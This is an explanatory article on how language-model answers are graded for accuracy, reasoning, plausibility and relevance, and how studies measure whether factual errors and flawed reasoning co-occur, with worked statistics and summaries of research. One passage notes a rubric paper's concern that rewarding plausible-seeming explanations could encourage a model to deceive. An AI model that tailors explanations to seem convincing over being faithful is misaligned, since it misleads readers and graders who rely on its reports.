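# Factual errors, poor reasoning and relevance in language-model answers: which failures occur together, and why a wrong answer can stay on topic

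## What do accuracy, plausibility and relevance mean when an answer is graded?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write replies to questions. Researchers and companies test these models by grading their answers. A multiple-choice answer can simply be marked right or wrong, but a free-text answer makes several claims, connects them by reasoning, and may or may not address the question, so graders often give it several scores. An answer can do well on one score and badly on another. For example, a legal answer can cite a statute that does not exist, yet reason clearly from it and stay on topic throughout. We need to know what each score measures before we can ask whether these failures tend to occur together, or why a wrong answer can stay on topic.

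*Accuracy* is whether an answer's factual claims are true or, when the grader uses a reference answer written by an expert, whether they match it. *Reasoning quality* is whether the stated steps support the conclusion, which a grader judges separately from the truth of the facts. *Relevance* is whether the answer addresses the question, whether or not it is correct. *Plausibility* is how believable the answer seems, which depends on the reader.

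Graders in medicine use much the same list. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies and sorted what human graders assessed into 17 dimensions, with reasoning under a different heading from accuracy and relevance. Their definition of relevance is a little stricter than the plain one above, because it also requires a response to leave out unnecessary or unrelated information. A long answer that deals with the question and then adds unrelated material would lose marks under their definition but not under the plain one.

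### Four answers to one question

Take the question "Why does water boil at a lower temperature on a mountain?" A liquid boils when its vapour pressure, the pressure that its vapour exerts, equals the pressure of its surroundings. Vapour pressure rises as the liquid warms. Air pressure falls with altitude, so on a mountain water needs less warming before the two are equal. It boils at 100 °C at sea level and at about 93 °C at 1,905 metres. Here are four possible answers, each with a name for reference:

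- Correct: "Air pressure falls with altitude. Water boils when its vapour pressure equals the pressure of the air around it, so on a mountain it boils at a lower temperature."
- Reversed pressure: "Air pressure rises with altitude. Higher pressure makes water boil at a lower temperature. So water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain."
- Cold air: "Mountain air is cold, so the water boils at a lower temperature."
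- Cooking: "Food takes longer to cook in boiling water on a mountain, so cooks there allow extra time or use a pressure cooker."

| Answer | Accuracy | Reasoning quality | Plausibility to a lay reader | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | High | High | High |
| Reversed pressure | Low: both premises are false | High: the conclusion follows from them | Depends on whether the reader knows that air thins with height | High |
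| Cold air | High: each statement is true by itself | Low: the first does not support the second | Probably high | High |
| Cooking | High | High | High | Low |

The plausibility grades are guesses, and only a survey of readers could confirm or correct them. A grader who knows the physics can fill in the other columns from the answers alone, though two of the entries take some judgement.

The two false premises in the reversed-pressure answer cancel out, so its conclusion is true. A grader who checked only the last sentence would pass the answer, even though that sentence just repeats what the question stated.

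The cold-air answer is harder to grade. Its "so" marks a bad inference, but a grader could also read the sentence as the false factual claim that cold air causes the lower boiling point. The table lists the mistake only under reasoning. A grader who lowers both scores for it counts it twice. If graders in a study did this often, factual and reasoning errors would appear in the same answers partly because of the double counting.

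### Two senses of "plausible"

Much of the research on explaining AI systems uses "plausibility" to describe how an explanation seems to its reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines it as how convincing an explanation of a model's behaviour is to humans. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which proposes a rubric for grading explanations, quotes a similar definition, "seemingly logical and coherent to human users", and another under which an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was right. The paper applies the word only to the evidence an explanation offers, out of concern that a rubric that rewards plausibility might encourage deception.

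Specialists often use "plausible" differently, to mean that an answer is sound. Tam and colleagues, for example, list the statement "The differential diagnoses were all plausible" under accuracy in their collection of sample questions. A differential diagnosis is the set of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and a doctor who calls one plausible means that it is medically sound for that patient. The doctor is judging accuracy or reasoning quality, in a field where the right answer is often a matter of degree.

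Another use of "plausible" falls between these. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), raters placed each answer choice on a five-point scale from "Impossible" to "Very Likely", with "Plausible" in the middle. Some ratings were made with an argument for or against the choice and some without. Arguments written by language models swayed the ratings of both people and other models. The answer choices themselves had not changed, which is a good reason to keep such ratings separate from accuracy.

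One way to keep the two senses apart is to have different people rate them. For *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a panel of five clinicians and a panel of ten laypeople rated the same 90 answers to medical cases. The clinicians scored medical accuracy and logical consistency, among other things, while the laypeople scored trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice. A physicist would immediately reject the cold-air answer to the boiling question, but many laypeople would probably accept it.

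### Reasoning traces and how they fit these terms

A *reasoning trace* is the set of intermediate steps that a model writes before or alongside its final answer. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, use the broader term "externalized reasoning" for any intermediate steps that an observer can inspect, including symbols and records of the software tools a model used. They distinguish faithful traces from valid ones. A trace is faithful if it reflects the information that the model relied on, which a researcher can test by altering a step and seeing whether the final answer changes. A faithful trace can still be wrong, because a trace is valid only if its steps are correct by the rules of the subject and consistent with each other and with the conclusion.

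Reasoning quality is separate from faithfulness, because a grader can see that the reversed-pressure conclusion follows from its premises without knowing what happened inside the model. Reasoning quality is also narrower than validity as Nwadike and colleagues define it. They require each step to be correct as well, and the reversed-pressure answer would fail that requirement.

Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, surveyed the many ways in which researchers grade traces and sorted them under four criteria:

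- Factuality: whether the facts in a step are true, going by the question itself or by outside knowledge.
- Validity: whether a step is logically correct, given the steps before it.
- Coherence: whether the earlier steps supply what a step needs, with no gap.
- Utility: whether a step makes progress towards the correct final answer.

Factuality is accuracy judged at each step of a trace. Judging each step matters when a trace contains a false step but still ends in a true answer, as in the reversed-pressure answer.

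Validity is the closest match for reasoning quality. Lee and Hockenmaier also describe a distinction between direct errors, which are bad inferences from sound premises, and accumulated errors, which are sound inferences from bad premises. The cold-air answer makes a direct error, and the reversed-pressure answer makes an accumulated one.

Coherence is partly a matter of reasoning quality, but it is hard to grade. Even the correct answer above never mentions that vapour pressure rises with temperature, which a physicist would take for granted but a schoolteacher might want written down. Lee and Hockenmaier report that human annotators disagree a good deal about which steps a writer may leave out, and they found few datasets or automatic methods for evaluating coherence.

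None of the terms used here really corresponds to utility. Utility resembles relevance, but it measures progress towards the correct answer, while relevance ignores correctness. The cooking answer has neither utility nor relevance. The cold-air answer is relevant, but its remark about the cold doesn't help reach the real explanation. Utility also differs from validity, because a logically wrong step sometimes leads to the right answer.

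Researchers also adapt these criteria, so the same label can mean slightly different things in different papers. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) scores faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality. Its instructions for scoring factuality include deductions for false facts and for unsupported assumptions, which are at least partly faults of reasoning. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) keeps the term "validity" but drops the requirement for strict logic, on the grounds that doctors often reason from evidence to the most likely explanation. A step passes if it is "clinically defensible" on the evidence available at that point, which is close to "plausible" in the expert's sense.

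### How graders produce the scores

The most familiar method is to have experts rate answers on a scale. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025) tested language models on life-cycle assessment, the study of a product's environmental effects from raw material to disposal. Reviewers rated scientific accuracy from 1, "poor", to 4, "expert / better than human". With four options, they could not choose a middle score. They separately scored how well the response explained itself, and for that score they were told to ignore whether the citations were correct. They were not told to ignore false statements, so a factual error could still have lowered the explanation score.

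Other studies use yes/no labels. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), a study of teachers in Sierra Leone, human raters judged whether each response made sense in the context of the question and, separately, whether it contained any inaccurate or fabricated information. To qualify for the main survey, they had to mark one sample response as lacking relevance and another as containing made-up facts, a sensible test of whether they could tell the two faults apart. However, a yes/no label for inaccuracy doesn't distinguish a wrong date from an invented source.

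A label can also combine two judgements. *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2* tested four models on 110 set questions about the methods of medical studies, and counted an assessment as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. On average, 72.95% of assessments passed. The paper also reports how often a right answer came with wrong reasoning (2.95%), which the combined label alone would not show.

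Comparison with a reference answer suits larger tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 737 free-text questions to 15 models, which produced 11,055 answers, far more than their experts could read. Their main metric, "correctness", compares each answer with one that an expert wrote. Three quarters of the score is factual F1, which falls when an answer adds claims missing from the reference or omits claims found there. The other quarter is similarity of meaning.

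A metric of this kind measures accuracy as agreement with a reference, which can differ from truth. Every statement in the cooking answer is true, but it would get a low accuracy score against a reference about air pressure because it is off topic and shares almost no claims with the reference. An accurate but incomplete answer loses marks in the same way.

Researchers usually score answers at this scale with an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to grade another model's answer. Manrique and colleagues averaged the correctness ratings of two judges, GPT-4.1 and GLM 5.2. They scored relevance separately, by how directly an answer addresses the question, whether or not it is right. On a subset of questions they also used a more detailed judge, which split each reference answer into ideas and recorded which of them the model's answer covered or contradicted. It also checked whether each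 legal rule the answer cited was correct, wrong or non-existent. Legal experts then scored a sample blind to check the judge.

What an LLM judge measures depends heavily on its prompt. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses a relevance prompt that tells the judge to pick the more relevant of two responses or declare a tie, without penalising ordinary factual errors. The exception is when the user asked for real, cited or current information and the response makes no attempt to give it. Under that prompt, the error in the reversed-pressure answer would not count against its relevance. Nwadike and colleagues prefer mechanical checks where possible, such as verifying the arithmetic or running a proof checker. They accept rubric-based judging as a fallback that gives weaker evidence. Human raters and LLM judges both have biases, which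 can push separate scores closer together.

A grader can combine accuracy and reasoning in one mark or score them separately. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal questions, uses the Thai bar's marking scheme, which gives one mark out of ten for the final answer and the reasoning together. A wrong final answer with good reasoning earns 2 to 4, and a right one with "somewhat acceptable" reasoning earns 2 to 5, so a mark of 3 could mean either. *GreekBarBench* (2025), built on the Greek bar exams, gives three scores: one for the facts of the case, one for the legal articles cited, and one for the analysis that applies the law to the facts. These separate scores can show whether the answers with wrong facts are also the ones with bad reasoning. The Thai mark cannot, though it may well be the fairer way to pass or fail a candidate.

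## How can a study show that two kinds of error go together?

A grader who scores facts and reasoning separately can count the answers that fail on both. The two kinds of error *co-occur* if there are more of these answers than chance would produce. For example, if a model gets facts wrong in half its answers and reasons badly in half, about a quarter will have both faults even if the two are unrelated, so co-occurrence would mean a larger share than that.

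Take an invented set of 200 answers. A grader has checked each one for factual errors and, separately, for flaws in its reasoning:

| | Reasoning flaw | No reasoning flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 35 (a) | 25 (b) | 60 |
| No factual error | 15 (c) | 125 (d) | 140 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 (n) |

Factual errors appear in 60 of the 200 answers, or 30%. If they were independent of reasoning flaws, they would also appear in about 30% of the 50 badly reasoned answers, which is 15:

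Expected count = (a + b) × (a + c) ÷ n = 60 × 50 ÷ 200 = 15

The actual count is 35, or 2.3 times the expected number. Researchers who study which diseases occur in the same patients also use this ratio, and *Statistical methods for constructing disease comorbidity networks from longitudinal inpatient data* warns that very rare diseases can make it too large. Rare errors can do the same. If two kinds of error each appeared in 2 of the 200 answers, the expected overlap would be 0.02 answers, so a single answer with both errors would give a ratio of 50.

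*Conditional rates* are easier to picture. They compare how often reasoning fails with and without a factual error:

With a factual error: a ÷ (a + b) = 35 ÷ 60 = 58%

Without one: c ÷ (c + d) = 15 ÷ 140 = 11%

The rates are different if we group the answers by reasoning instead. Factual errors appear in 70% of the badly reasoned answers and 17% of the others.

The *odds ratio* is the same from either direction. The odds of a reasoning flaw are the number of answers with one divided by the number without. They are 35 to 25 when the facts are wrong and 15 to 125 when the facts are right. Dividing the first by the second gives:

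Odds ratio = (a × d) ÷ (b × c) = (35 × 125) ÷ (25 × 15) = 11.7

An odds ratio of 1 means that the two errors are independent, and a ratio above 1 means that they occur in the same answer more often than chance predicts. Here the odds ratio is 11.7, but bad reasoning is only about 5.4 times as likely when the facts are wrong (58% compared with 11%).

*Phi* puts the association on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for independence:

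Phi = (ad − bc) ÷ √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] = 4,000 ÷ 7,937 = 0.50

Phi is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two yes/no labels, as Olivier and Bell (2013) explain in *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables*. Two other common correlations, Spearman's and Kendall's, give the same number for such labels, according to *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*.

All of these figures depend on how the grader applied the labels. Suppose 10 of the 35 answers in the top left cell are there only because the grader counted one bad inference as both a factual error and a reasoning flaw, as could happen with the cold-air answer. Moving those 10 to the "reasoning flaw only" cell cuts the odds ratio from 11.7 to 5.0 and phi from 0.50 to 0.33. The errors would still go together, but much of the original association would have come from double counting.

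### When nearly every answer is on topic

Suppose the grader also checks relevance and finds only 6 of the 200 answers off topic, 4 of which contain a factual error.

| | Off topic | On topic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| No factual error | 2 | 138 | 140 |
| Total | 6 | 194 | 200 |

Phi is now 0.14, which looks like a weak association, but it would reach only 0.27 even if all 6 off-topic answers contained factual errors, because 54 factually wrong answers would still be on topic. Nearly all the answers get the top score for relevance, which leaves little variation for accuracy to correlate with (a *ceiling effect*). Olivier and Bell show that phi can reach 1 only when the two errors are equally common.

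The odds ratio has no such limit, and here it is 4.9. Another option is to divide phi by its highest possible value, which gives 0.52 for off-topic answers and 0.57 for reasoning flaws, where the highest possible phi is 0.88. By this measure the two associations are about equally strong, but Olivier and Bell repeat a warning against using it when the two rates are far apart, as they are here.

Neither adjustment makes up for having only six off-topic answers. If relevance and accuracy were independent, 4 or more of the 6 would contain a factual error about 7% of the time, so the result could easily be due to chance. An association in the opposite direction would be even harder to detect. Even the most extreme result, no factual errors in any of the 6, would occur by chance about 11% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. *Rarity of microbial species*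 describes the same problem in ecology, where species can be so rare that even the most extreme overlap possible may be too likely by chance to count as evidence.

Yet in this example, 56 of the 60 factually wrong answers (93%) are on topic, compared with 99% of the right ones. Whatever the value of phi, users can seldom spot a wrong answer by checking whether it addresses the question. A study that reports only the correlation leaves out both percentages.

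Real ratings can be even more lopsided. In *QGEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2024), three annotators rated 3,000 exam-style questions, most of them written by language models, on seven criteria from 1 to 3. Relevance meant whether a question was relevant to a given passage and asked for key information from it. The average relevance score was 2.991, so at least 99% of the ratings were 3. Two of the models got a 3 from every annotator on every question, so the correlation between relevance and anything else is undefined for those models.

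A ceiling also makes it harder to check whether annotators agree. Fu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha for relevance was only 0.23 in the first round, even though almost every rating was the same. When low scores are this rare, alpha depends heavily on whether the annotators give them to the same few questions. The annotators reviewed and discussed disagreements in a second round, after which alpha rose to 0.44 for relevance. It reached 0.80 for whether a question matched its intended answer, a criterion with more low scores.

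### Looking only at wrong answers

Researchers often collect a model's wrong answers and sort them by what went wrong. This can show developers what to fix, but it can't show whether two kinds of error go together.

Suppose a researcher throws away the 125 answers with neither error and studies the 75 flawed ones. The other three cells are unchanged, but d is now 0:

Phi = (35 × 0 − 25 × 15) ÷ √(60 × 15 × 50 × 25) = −0.35

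In this smaller set, the same two errors now seem negatively correlated. Every answer with correct facts has a reasoning flaw, because the researcher discarded the answers with neither error. So reasoning flaws appear in 100% of the answers with correct facts and 58% of those with factual errors. The selection alone can produce a negative correlation, an effect called Berkson's paradox. If the two errors had been independent in the full set, with the same totals of 60 and 50, phi among the flawed answers would have been −0.72.

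A researcher might instead keep only the 60 answers with factual errors and find bad reasoning in 58% of them. That figure alone wouldn't show a link, because the researcher would also have discarded the factually correct answers needed for comparison. Bad reasoning appeared in 11% of those. If it had also appeared in 58% of them, factual errors would have had no connection with bad reasoning.

Many error analyses include only answers whose final conclusion is wrong. Since either kind of error can cause a wrong conclusion, this selection also distorts the correlation between the two. It would exclude flawed answers that reach a true conclusion, such as the reversed-pressure one.

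Keeping only the *correct* answers causes trouble too. In the invented set, 75% of all answers reason soundly, but among the factually correct ones the figure is 89% (125 of 140). Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give a formula for this gap:

Gap = covariance of the two scores ÷ share of answers kept

With yes/no scores, the *covariance* is the share of answers that pass both checks minus the share expected under independence. Here it is 0.625 − (0.75 × 0.70) = 0.10. Dividing by the 0.70 of answers kept gives a gap of 0.14, or 14 percentage points. The gap is zero only if the scores are uncorrelated, so anyone who filters by correctness needs to know the correlation to tell whether the filter matters.

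Pan and Pan tested whether reasoning traces are more faithful when the model's answer is correct. They gave models arithmetic problems, changed one intermediate value, and checked whether the new answer changed to match. GLM-5.3 passed this check on 50.7% of 1,000 problems, and on 58.1% of those it had originally answered correctly. The three other models that made mistakes on the original problems also passed more often on the ones they had answered correctly, but for two of them the difference was small enough to be chance. Pan and Pan recommend scoring every answer, right or wrong, whenever the test allows it.

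### One label for each answer

An error analysis can also lose co-occurrence through its labels. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMEval-Fair*, tested nearly 60 models on university exam questions in Chinese. They sampled incorrect responses and sorted them by hand into five categories, with exactly one label for each response. When a response had several faults, the annotators used whichever label came first in a fixed order:

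1. Gaps in disciplinary knowledge, where the model lacks the subject knowledge it needs.
2. Misunderstanding of the question.
3. Logical reasoning errors.
4. Factual inaccuracies.
5. Failure to follow the required format.

If annotators applied this scheme to the 75 flawed answers, the 35 with both faults would all count as reasoning errors, because reasoning errors come before factual inaccuracies. The report would list 50 reasoning errors and 25 factual errors. But if the annotators decided that the false facts came from gaps in subject knowledge, all 60 answers with false facts would move to the top category, leaving 15 reasoning errors. Reasoning errors would make up 67% of the failures in the first case and 20% in the second, and neither report would show any overlap.

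The definitions separate the categories further. Zhang and colleagues define a logical reasoning error as one where the model "possesses the relevant knowledge" but reasons badly from it, so a response can't count as a reasoning error if the model lacks the knowledge and also reasons badly.

In their results, knowledge gaps made up 47.7% of failures and misunderstandings 39.8%, leaving 12.5% for the other three categories. Some responses in the two largest groups may also have contained reasoning errors, so the percentages can't show how common those errors were. A fixed order is a reasonable way to get annotators to label consistently, and it suits a study meant to identify one main cause for each failure. To measure co-occurrence, a study has to allow several labels per answer. Manrique and colleagues did this by letting their more detailed judge attach more than one of four error types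 to an answer.

Zhang and colleagues also used an LLM judge, which scored all the responses from 0 to 3. A wrong answer got 0 if its explanation was wrong and 1 if the explanation was partially reasonable. A correct answer got 2 for a partially reasonable explanation and 3 for a reasonable one. The scale has no score for a correct answer with a wrong explanation, so a judge must give such an answer a score that doesn't fit it. The risk-of-bias study described earlier found answers of this kind.

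### Comparing answers or comparing models

So far each answer has counted as one case. A researcher can also average the scores for each model and correlate the averages, which shows whether models that often get facts wrong also tend to reason badly. A correlation across individual answers shows whether an answer with a factual error is more likely to contain bad reasoning too.

Suppose two models wrote 100 of the 200 answers each. The weaker model made 50 factual errors and 40 reasoning flaws, while the stronger one made 10 of each. Because the weaker model made more of both, the two kinds of error would be correlated across all 200 answers even if they were independent within each model. In that case, we would expect both errors in 20 of the weaker model's answers (50 × 40 ÷ 100) and 1 of the stronger model's. The total is 21, compared with the 15 we expected when we ignored which model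 wrote each answer. So combining the two models accounts for 6 of the 20 extra answers with both errors in the original table, and 14 remain to be explained.

The two correlations can have opposite signs. In the Colombian law study by Manrique and colleagues, relevance and correctness had a correlation of 0.08 across answers and −0.46 across the 15 models.

A difficult question, like a weak model, can make both kinds of error more likely, so they appear together even if neither causes the other. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) examines a similar problem, whether two models fail on the same tasks more often than would be expected by chance. It estimates how likely each model is to fail at a given level of difficulty, then simulates independent failures at those rates and uses the result as the baseline. The same method would work for two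 kinds of error in one model's answers.

The result depends on how a study measures difficulty. Pan and Pan grouped their arithmetic problems by the number of operations they could alter, and differences between these groups accounted for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap. When they used the size of the change in the correct answer instead, the share was 26.6%. Neither measure captures everything that makes a problem hard, so difficulty could also explain some of the remaining gap.

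### Raters who disagree

The calculations above assume the grader's labels are correct. Suppose instead that the grader gets one label in ten wrong on each criterion, at random. For the same answers, phi between factual errors and reasoning flaws would fall on average from 0.50 to 0.29, and the odds ratio from 11.7 to 3.7, because the mistakes would put some answers in the wrong cells.

For scores on a scale, the usual formula uses *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers:

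Measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

Single ratings are often not very reliable. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), individual human ratings had reliabilities of 0.49 to 0.55, although averaging several raters' scores raised reliability to an acceptable level. If both scores had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.50 would be measured as 0.25.

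LLM judges also add noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two models score the same responses 50 times. Reliability was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, which would reduce a true correlation of 0.50 to about 0.29 and 0.39, respectively. These figures measure only a judge's consistency across runs, and a consistent judge could still disagree with experts.

Very noisy ratings can make even a perfect relationship look weak. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) estimated a reliability of only 0.093 for human ratings averaged by occupation. At that reliability, the expected correlation between the ratings and even an error-free score is at most about 0.30. The paper notes that this limit depends on assumptions about the errors and that the reliability estimate is uncertain.

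A researcher can estimate the true correlation by dividing the measured one by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. If the reliability estimates are too low, the corrected correlation will be too high and can even exceed 1, the highest possible value. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this correction and lowers such values to 1. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. When one rater gives both scores, a halo effect can push them in the same direction and make the measured correlation too high rather than too low.

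Averaging over many answers removes much of the noise, so two scoring methods can agree about models but disagree about individual answers. The two automatic methods used by Manrique and colleagues ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97, but on individual answers the correlation was only 0.56. *Whose Gold?* (2026) warns against treating a stable ranking of models as evidence that the ratings of single items are reliable. A study of whether two kinds of error occur in the same answer should therefore check how well its raters agree on individual answers.

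## Do factual errors and poor reasoning occur in the same answers?

To test whether factual errors and poor reasoning occur together, a study would need to rate the accuracy and reasoning of every answer separately, whether the answer is right or wrong. The studies that come closest label faults in the text and, separately, whether the final answer is right. The final answer is easier to label, but a wrong one can result from a factual error, a bad inference or both. The results also vary widely with the task and with what the graders counted as an error.

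### False steps and wrong final answers

The strongest association comes from physics. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) used 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved every question once, in numbered steps, producing 237 reasoning traces. Reviewers recorded whether the final answer was right and, separately, which step contained the first false claim.

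| | At least one false step | No false step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer | 83 | 0 | 83 |
| Right final answer | 24 | 130 | 154 |
| Total | 107 | 130 | 237 |

If the two labels were unrelated, about 37 traces would have both a wrong answer and a false step (83 × 107 ÷ 237). In fact, 83 did, and the phi coefficient is 0.81. The odds ratio has no finite value because one cell of the two-by-two table is empty.

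That cell is empty almost by definition, because the reviewers counted any false claim about the problem as a false step, and a trace that ends in a wrong answer must contain at least one. A sound solution could have been placed there if the answer key was wrong, but Yeadon and colleagues checked for such mistakes. They judged the official answer to be wrong or physically defective for 16 of the 99 questions they examined closely, and corrected the key for 14 of the 79 they kept.

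The right answers are more informative, because the definitions allow them to contain false steps. Only 24 of the 154 right answers (16%) did. The true number may be higher, because the reviewers had access to the reference answers, and Yeadon and colleagues point out that this could have made subtle errors easier to miss when the final answer was right. If the reviewers missed false steps in another 24 right answers, phi would fall to 0.66.

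Physicists annotated 174 of the traces, and two language models debated the labels for all 237. The two methods agreed on whether a trace contained an error in 79% of the traces they both covered. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which method had proposed which label. These decisions determined 16 of the 24 cases where a right answer had a false step.

A bigger limitation for our question is that a "false step" can be a misremembered formula, an arithmetic slip or a bad deduction. Yeadon and colleagues tried to separate these in a pilot, in which six annotators also judged whether each trace was coherent and what type of error it contained. The annotators gave the same coherence rating in 92.2% of judgements, and two error types accounted for 74.5% of the type labels, so Yeadon and colleagues dropped both questions. A coherence rating that hardly varies has the same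 ceiling problem as a relevance score when nearly every answer is on topic.

### Benchmark averages and single answers

Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, report a correlation of 0.74 between a reasoning score and accuracy on standard tests. This is not strong evidence that factual errors and poor reasoning occur in the same answers, because the correlation describes averages rather than single answers, and the score measures the form of an argument more than its soundness.

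The score draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of how arguments work, in which evidence supports a claim through a general rule called a warrant. It also draws on the psychologist John Flavell's work on how people monitor their own thinking. A classifier labels each sentence of a reasoning trace with one or more of eight roles, such as claim, evidence, qualifier (a hedge) or monitoring (a check on progress). The score combines two parts:

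Score = 0.7 × state validity + 0.3 × transition coherence

State validity measures how closely each sentence's labels match a list of approved combinations, averaged over the trace. A plain claim gets 1, for example, while a claim with a hedge gets 0.5. Transition coherence depends on the moves between sentences:

Transition coherence = ½ × [(good moves − bad moves) ÷ all moves + 1]

Moving from evidence to a claim is good, but moving from monitoring to a hedge is bad because it suggests that the model is expressing doubt without making progress.

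Neither part of the score measures whether the evidence is true or whether the claim follows from it. The reversed-pressure answer about boiling water would probably score well, since it states two premises firmly and draws a conclusion from them. Kim and Yang say that the score doesn't measure factual correctness, and list fluent reasoning from a false premise as one of its known failures.

They tested seven models on up to 100 questions from each of 39 benchmarks and collected 26,320 traces. For each of the 273 pairs of model and benchmark, they calculated the average score and the percentage of right answers. The correlation between the two is 0.74 across all the pairs. Within each model, across the 39 benchmarks, it ranges from 0.78 to 0.91.

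Looking at one model at a time removes the differences between strong and weak models, but the benchmarks still differ in difficulty. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, gpt-oss-120b got 99% of the questions right and had an average score of 0.751. On graduate-level questions about literature and the arts, it got 41% right and had an average score of 0.497. If models hedge more when questions are hard, difficulty alone could produce much of the correlation.

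There are also large exceptions. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 had almost identical average scores (0.582 and 0.581), but Claude got 32% of the answers right and DeepSeek got 92%.

The effect is much smaller between single answers. Right answers scored higher than wrong ones in all six subject areas, but the gaps ranged from 0.038 in business, economics and law to 0.071 in the natural sciences, while gpt-oss-120b's two averages above are 0.254 apart. Even these small gaps are calculated across questions of different difficulty and answers from different models.

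Kim and Yang also compared pairs of answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. GPT-4.1, acting as an LLM judge, preferred the higher-scoring answer in 64% of mathematics questions, 56% of coding questions and 50% of creative writing tasks. Guessing would achieve 50%. The judge's preference is a rough substitute for accuracy, but the result suggests that form and quality are linked in mathematics.

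Kim and Yang found similar evidence in a training experiment. They trained a small model on arithmetic problems, rewarding right answers and longer reasoning. Adding the argument score to the reward raised accuracy from 77.9% to 84.7% on GSM8K and from 57.9% to 59.9% on a set of science questions. Better-structured reasoning may help a model reach the right answer, at least in arithmetic. The experiment didn't measure how often an answer has both false facts and bad reasoning.

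### Invented details and wrong diagnoses

In medicine, *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found almost no association between factual errors and poor reasoning when measured answer by answer. The researchers gave seven models 67 difficult cases of patients with digestive symptoms. They took the cases from printed Chinese casebooks and left out any they could find online. Each model answered each case four times, listing several possible diagnoses and choosing the most likely one, for a total of 1,876 responses.

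Four physicians checked every response against the patient's record for invented details, such as a symptom or test that the record didn't mention, and found them in 685 responses (37%). A separate panel of three senior gastroenterologists judged the diagnoses. An invented symptom is a factual error about the case, while a wrong diagnosis is a wrong conclusion, whatever caused it. The definition of an invented detail excluded false statements about medicine in general, so the study covers only part of what we mean by accuracy.

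Yang and colleagues calculated the association at two levels. For the first, they counted the responses with invented details in each of 28 sets (seven models, four rounds each) and compared the counts with diagnostic accuracy. Sets with more of these responses tended to have fewer correct diagnoses (correlation −0.458, p = 0.014).

The second analysis used individual responses, one model at a time. The phi coefficient between invented details and wrong answers ranged from 0 to 0.128. The association was statistically significant only for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose odds of including a useful diagnosis were about half as high when the response contained an invented detail (odds ratio 0.516). Even this result could be due to chance, because seven independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 30% of the time if there were no association.

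Models that invented details more often tended to be less accurate at diagnosis, but an invented detail in a particular response is only weak evidence that the response is wrong. The relationship across models is less certain than its p-value suggests, because each model's four rounds are nearly repeats of each other. With only seven independent points, a correlation of −0.458 would have a p-value of about 0.30. Gemini-1.5-pro also fits the pattern poorly, since it invented details in 63% of its responses, more than any other model, but ranked fourth of the seven in accuracy.

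The limit on phi that affects rare errors doesn't explain the low values here. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented details in 21% of its responses and failed to include a useful diagnosis in 24%, so its phi could have been as high as 0.93. Sample size is a bigger concern. With 268 independent responses from each model, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a phi of about 0.17. But each set of 268 consists of 67 cases answered four times. If a model's four responses to a case were always identical, there would be only 67 independent responses, and the detectable phi would rise to about 0.34. The responses were similar but not identical, so the real figure lies between 0.17 and 0.34. The results are good evidence against an association as strong as the 0.50 in our invented set of 200 answers, but the study could easily have missed a weak one.

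Yes/no labels also can't show how one fault leads to another within an answer. Experts can describe this if they are free to record every fault they see. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own research papers. A system built on Mixtral-8x7B retrieved passages from the papers and answered the questions. The team sorted the faults into 20 patterns and labelled each answer with every pattern that applied.

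One question was about "BVI noise", which a helicopter makes when a rotor blade hits the swirling air left by another blade. BVI stands for "Blade Vortex Interaction", but the system expanded it as "Boundary Value Problem" and then discussed the wrong kind of sound source. A grader could reasonably count the second mistake as a new factual error or as a consequence of the first.

Counting how often two of these codes appear on the same answer could measure co-occurrence. For incorrect answers and hallucinations, Martin-Boyle and colleagues instead count the experts who reported each problem. In a second phase, ten other scientists each reviewed answers to twelve questions about their own papers. All ten noticed a misinterpretation of a paper and five noticed a contradiction or a logical error, but these could have been in different answers.

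In the second phase, only one of the ten experts noticed invented citation details without help, while eight found them when working through a checklist. Counting overlaps in free comments alone would therefore miss many answers with more than one fault.

### The main cause of a wrong answer

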